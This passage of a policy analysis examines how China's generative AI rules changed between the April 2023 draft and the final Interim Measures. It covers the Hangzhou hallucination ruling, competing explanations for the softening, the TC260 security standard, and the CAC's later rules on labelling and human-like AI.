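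### One chatbot under both texts

Suppose a Chinese company has its staff test a chatbot for two months, then opens it to the public. A school-leaver asks about a university, and the chatbot describes a campus that does not exist.

During the tests, the company would probably have had no obligations under the draft, though the words "research and development" made this uncertain. The Interim Measures exempt the company until it serves the public. But both versions regulate the training data and annotation behind a public service, so a dataset that the company assembled unlawfully during the tests would be a problem at launch.

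Under the draft, the company would have had to apply to the CAC for a security assessment, file its algorithm, verify users' names and be able to guarantee the truth of its training data before opening the chatbot. Under the final rules, it needs the assessment and the filing only if the chatbot can sway opinion or mobilise people, though a cautious company would assume that it can. The company must also sign agreements with registered users, state whom the service is for, and be able to show effective measures to improve its training data. The deep synthesis rules still require it to verify users' names.

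The two versions differ most in the case of the invented campus. Under the draft, the answer itself would have breached the requirement of truth. Once the company found the error or a user reported it, the company would have had to stop generating the false answer, filter it and, within three months, prevent a repeat. If the company refused an order to correct the problem, it would have risked a fine and the closure of the service. Under the Interim Measures, the company must deal with the user's complaint, but one wrong answer does not put it in breach if it has taken effective measures to improve accuracy. The duties to remove content, retrain and report apply only if the answer is illegal, and a mistake about a campus probably is not.

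The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on almost exactly these facts in December 2025. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the judgment. Earlier that year, a man surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about a campus. The chatbot's replies included a statement that the information was correct and a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the company that provided the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim because it read the final Article 4 as a duty to take measures, not to guarantee error-free results. The company had prominently warned users that answers might be wrong and had used the industry's usual techniques to improve accuracy. Liang had also failed to prove any loss, so his claim might well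 have failed under the April wording too, but the company would have found it harder to argue that it had met its duties.

In a comment on the judgment, however, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained that the court considered a provider at fault once its chatbot generates content that the law forbids. If the chatbot had incited separatism instead of inventing a campus, the company could not have relied on its warnings, and Article 14 would have required it to stop and remove the content, correct the model and report the incident.

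## What analysts infer from the changes

Analysts broadly agree that the CAC made concessions in 2023, but they give different explanations, often several in the same paper. These include objections from experts and companies, a weak economy, resistance from other ministries, and a wish to reassure investors. None of the analysts could use the comments or the government's internal drafts, so the best checks on their explanations are the dates, the wording and what the CAC did afterwards.

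### Experts and companies

Sheehan's first paper on China's AI rules came out on 10 July 2023, three days before the final text. In it, Sheehan called the April draft's requirements "extremely demanding". A note added after publication describes the final version as "significantly less restrictive".

The paper also described how China makes such rules as a four-layer "policy funnel". The top layer is real-world events and conditions, such as ChatGPT's release, that create demand for policy and limit the options. The second is Xi Jinping's views and Party ideology, which determine what counts as a problem and which solutions are unacceptable. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists debate solutions. In the fourth, ministries and Party bodies turn some of these ideas into rules and compete for influence over those rules. Sheehan stresses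 that proposals move back and forth between the layers.

In this model, outsiders have influence only where the top leadership has left the details open. Sheehan thinks the leadership left them open for AI. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not describe him as directing the AI rules. The rules are also less uncompromising than policies in which Xi takes a personal interest.

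The evidence for the model is strongest for the CAC's earlier rules. In his 2024 paper, Sheehan took distinctive terms from finished rules and traced them back through Chinese media and policy debates. He traced "algorithmic recommendation", for example, to official anger at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms threatened the Party's control over which stories people saw. Sheehan promised to examine the debate over the generative AI rules in a third paper, but it does not seem to have appeared. The nearest substitute is the passage on "unprecedented pushback" in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 history, which Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer, but that passage does not trace any clause to a named proposal.

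The changes are still good evidence of expert influence. The CAC relaxed the demands that engineers could not meet, such as guaranteed truth in training data. The drafters could not have identified those clauses just by wanting to help the industry. Somebody with technical knowledge probably pointed them out, although that person may have worked at a government institute or at the CAC itself.

### The economy and the American lead

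Singer and Sheehan also offer a broader explanation, arguing that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. The leadership loosens its rules to encourage growth when it feels behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tightens control when it feels strong. In 2021, for example, the economy grew by 8.4 percent, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the government was cracking down on its technology companies.

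By the end of 2022, both conditions had reversed. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and new American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. Economic growth that year fell to 3.1 percent, property investment fell by 10 percent, and people protested in the streets against the Covid lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023.

Most of this, however, happened before the CAC published its strict draft in April 2023. The June unemployment figure came too late to affect the CAC's adoption of the rules on 23 May, though it could have influenced the weeks before signature. Singer and Sheehan explain the strict draft by arguing that regulators initially followed their established, control-focused approach, which is plausible for an agency whose main job is policing online content. But somebody then had to change the CAC's mind within about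 six weeks. The state of the economy doesn't identify who did, though it helps explain why the objections were well received.

A second CAC retreat supports the economic explanation. Angela Zhang writes that in September 2023, after complaints from companies and investors, the CAC proposed exempting most ordinary business from its security assessments for sending data abroad. AI experts probably did not prompt that change, so the CAC seems to have been under pressure to ease burdens on business generally.

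The cycle is harder to test as a general theory. In the three pre-2025 periods that Singer and Sheehan describe, technological confidence and economic strength rose and fell together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. They diverged in early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan do not claim to know which way policy will go.

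Analysts also suggest a different reason for the easing, which is that officials may have decided chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches far fewer people than a viral post. This explanation would fit the narrower security assessment, but not the political content rules, which the CAC left almost intact.

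### Bargaining between ministries

Angela Zhang writes that the final text "appears to be a compromised product after intense negotiations" between the CAC and other authorities, and that the advocates of AI development won. Zhang cites no source for the negotiations. The indirect evidence is that the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC, which all promote AI, signed the final rules.

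Singer and Sheehan give particular weight to the NDRC's position as second signatory. They explain that signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, and they see the NDRC's place as a sign that it was challenging the CAC's dominance of AI policy. This interpretation looks doubtful when the rules are compared with other CAC-led documents on algorithms and AI.

| Document | Signatories after the CAC, in order |
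|---|---|
| Guidance on algorithms, September 2021 | Party publicity department, education, science, industry, public security, culture, market regulation, broadcasting |
| Recommendation algorithm rules, December 2021 | Industry, public security, market regulation |
| Deep synthesis rules, November 2022 | Industry, public security |
| Generative AI rules, July 2023 | NDRC, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting |
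| Labelling rules, March 2025 | Industry, public security, broadcasting |
| Human-like AI rules, April 2026 | NDRC, industry, public security, market regulation |

The state bodies always appear in the same relative order, which matches the State Council's standard list of its departments. The NDRC is third on that list, after the foreign and defence ministries. Once the CAC had put itself first as the lead agency, the NDRC would have come second regardless of how much it had contributed.

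The NDRC's signature is better evidence, because the NDRC did not sign the two earlier sets of rules. However, the CAC habitually adds signatories at the final stage, and it had an obvious reason to ask the NDRC because the 2023 rules touch on computing power and industrial policy.

The wording offers somewhat better support for the idea that other ministries contributed to the text. The new articles on chips, shared computing power and public training data deal with industrial policy, which is not the CAC's speciality. Angela Zhang also points out that the final rules cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which the April draft did not. The science ministry is mainly responsible for that law. The promotional articles plausibly came from these ministries. It is less clear that the same ministries made the CAC drop the requirement to guarantee truth, because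 the CAC could have accepted the new articles without changing the old ones.

### The rules as a signal

Angela Zhang focuses more on the effects of the finished rules than on who softened them. Zhang's argument draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by informing people of what the authorities want and by giving them a common point around which to coordinate.

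Zhang thinks both effects are especially strong in China. Officials and judges answer to their superiors and have wide discretion, so they look for clues about current policy. A formal rule is a better clue than a speech because several agencies with conflicting interests had to agree on it. Deletions from a draft can also be informative. In 2015 a draft foreign investment law proposed tighter control of the offshore structures through which Chinese internet companies raise foreign money. The final law of 2019 omitted those provisions, and many investors took this to mean that the government would tolerate the structures.

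Zhang argues that the Interim Measures "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" because they largely repeat existing duties and forbid infringement of intellectual property in training without defining what counts as infringement. Their main effect, in Zhang's view, is to signal to investors that the crackdown of 2020–2022, which cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than a trillion dollars, will not extend to AI. They also encourage regulators and courts to be lenient. Zhang adds that the rules' interim status weakens the signal.

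The Hangzhou judgment on the invented campus fits Zhang's prediction about the courts. But Zhang also describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed, and cites lawyers who found it stricter than the traditional assessment for online services. That description is compatible with Zhang's claim about the rules' "protective value" only if the phrase means protection against harms such as privacy violations and copyright infringement, because the rules still strongly protected the Party against unwelcome speech.

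A rule's effect on investors does not show why officials wrote it that way. The government may have wanted to send investors a signal, or the CAC may have fixed an unworkable draft and investors then drew their own conclusions. Zhang's account of China's economic troubles makes a deliberate signal plausible, but no document shows an official giving that as the reason.

### Why a match does not prove influence

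The accounting firm PwC (2023) wrote that the final rules had fully absorbed feedback on the draft. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports that the CAC narrowed the scope and reduced providers' duties "following feedback from different actors". The changes did come after the feedback, but the CAC could have made them because a company complained, the NDRC objected, a leader wanted faster growth, or its own staff reconsidered.

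Distinctive wording could separate these possibilities, because an unusual phrase that appeared in a scholar's proposal in May and then in the July rules would be hard to explain as coincidence. The best candidate is the limit on security assessments that seven scholars had proposed, but its wording came from the CAC's own 2018 rules. The scholars may well have persuaded the CAC to restore the limit, but analysts cannot tell from the wording.

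The CAC kept providers responsible for whatever their models generate, despite the public doubts of Toner and of the law professor in China Daily. It conceded a good deal on accuracy, data quality and deadlines, but almost nothing on responsibility for forbidden content. If good arguments from outside had been enough, the concessions would probably have been spread more evenly. The CAC seems instead to have given way where its central task was not at stake. Pressure from experts, ministries or the leadership could have led it to do this. The pattern therefore suggests that outsiders had limited influence, but does not show who influenced the changes.

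Some additions are hard to attribute to industry. Companies had little reason to ask for a duty to report their users to the authorities. Chinese developers may have welcomed the government's power to block foreign services, but there is no public sign that they asked for it.

The CAC probably has better evidence. The drafting unit's internal account of how it handled the comments and the version adopted on 23 May would together settle much of the argument.

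### Standards and filings after July 2023

Officials can soften a rule's text and still be as strict in practice. The main document to check for this is *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in draft in October 2023 and in final form on 29 February 2024. Zou and Zhang explain that it covers training data, models, security measures and the security assessment, and that regulators use it as a reference when they judge a service.

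The requirements set numerical limits for duties that the Interim Measures leave vague. A provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. In a test on sampled questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

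These figures support the claim of softening in one respect, because a 90 percent pass mark allows for some mistakes by models and the April draft did not. But "effective measures" now means building question banks, sampling data and documenting the results, and most of this work concerns forbidden content. Singer and Sheehan call the resulting system "still highly burdensome" but say it gave developers a clearer path to compliance. In 2025 the requirements became a national standard. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow it.

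The CAC has accepted filings at a growing rate. According to Singer and Sheehan, 64 generative AI services completed the process in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The CAC reported a total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026, which implies another 943 in 22 months, or about 43 a month, compared with 20 a month in 2024. The process has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots. The figures are weaker evidence of how strict it is, because they leave out services that the CAC turned away and companies that gave up. Singer and Sheehan also report that CAC teams focused strongly on politically sensitive questions when they audited models, and they think the faster approvals may reflect the government's confidence in its ability to control the answers. If so, the faster approvals don't mean that the government has loosened its control of content.

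### The CAC's later drafts

If the CAC routinely publishes a harsh draft and then softens it, the 2023 case needs no special explanation. Two later sets of rules allow a rough test of whether it does.

In September 2024 the CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content. The final version, issued in March 2025 and effective that September, requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The clearest relaxation concerns app stores. Under the draft, they had to verify that an app provided the required labelling function. Under the final Article 7, they must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, check the developer's materials on labelling. This saves app stores some technical work but keeps their main duty, so the change is much smaller than those of 2023.

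The rules on human-like AI are a better comparison. They deal with companion chatbots, which according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis significantly expands Chinese AI governance beyond content control, to harms such as addiction. The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 covered any product that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The CAC again took comments for 30 days, until 25 January, and five agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026.

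The final text has a narrower scope than the draft. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), it covers only "continuous" emotional interaction. Han Kun's 2026 commentary quotes a new list of services that the rules do not cover if they involve no such interaction: customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. A University of Cologne blog calls the scope "narrowly drawn". The change matters a good deal to developers of ordinary office assistants with a friendly manner.

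For children, however, the rules became stricter. The draft would have let minors use emotional companionship services with a guardian's explicit consent. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 can use other human-like services. The CAC narrowed the rules where they might have covered harmless products and tightened them where the danger to users seemed greatest, so it does not simply weaken its drafts across the board.

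The same rules cast doubt on two of the clues from 2023. The NDRC again signed second, but this time the text was tougher on companies in an important respect. In 2023, the addition of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress looked like a win for the science ministry. This time, the December draft cited that law as a legal basis, but the final rules left it out. They also left out the Civil Code, which suggests tidying more than a change of policy.

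It is again hard to tell who prompted a change. While the comment period was still open, two other Han Kun lawyers wrote that the term "emotional interaction" might need further definition, and three months later the CAC narrowed it. But the term's breadth was easy to notice, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports "heated discussion" of the draft among China's AI community. Many people could have raised the same point, including officials at the four ministries and agencies that signed the final rules with the CAC.
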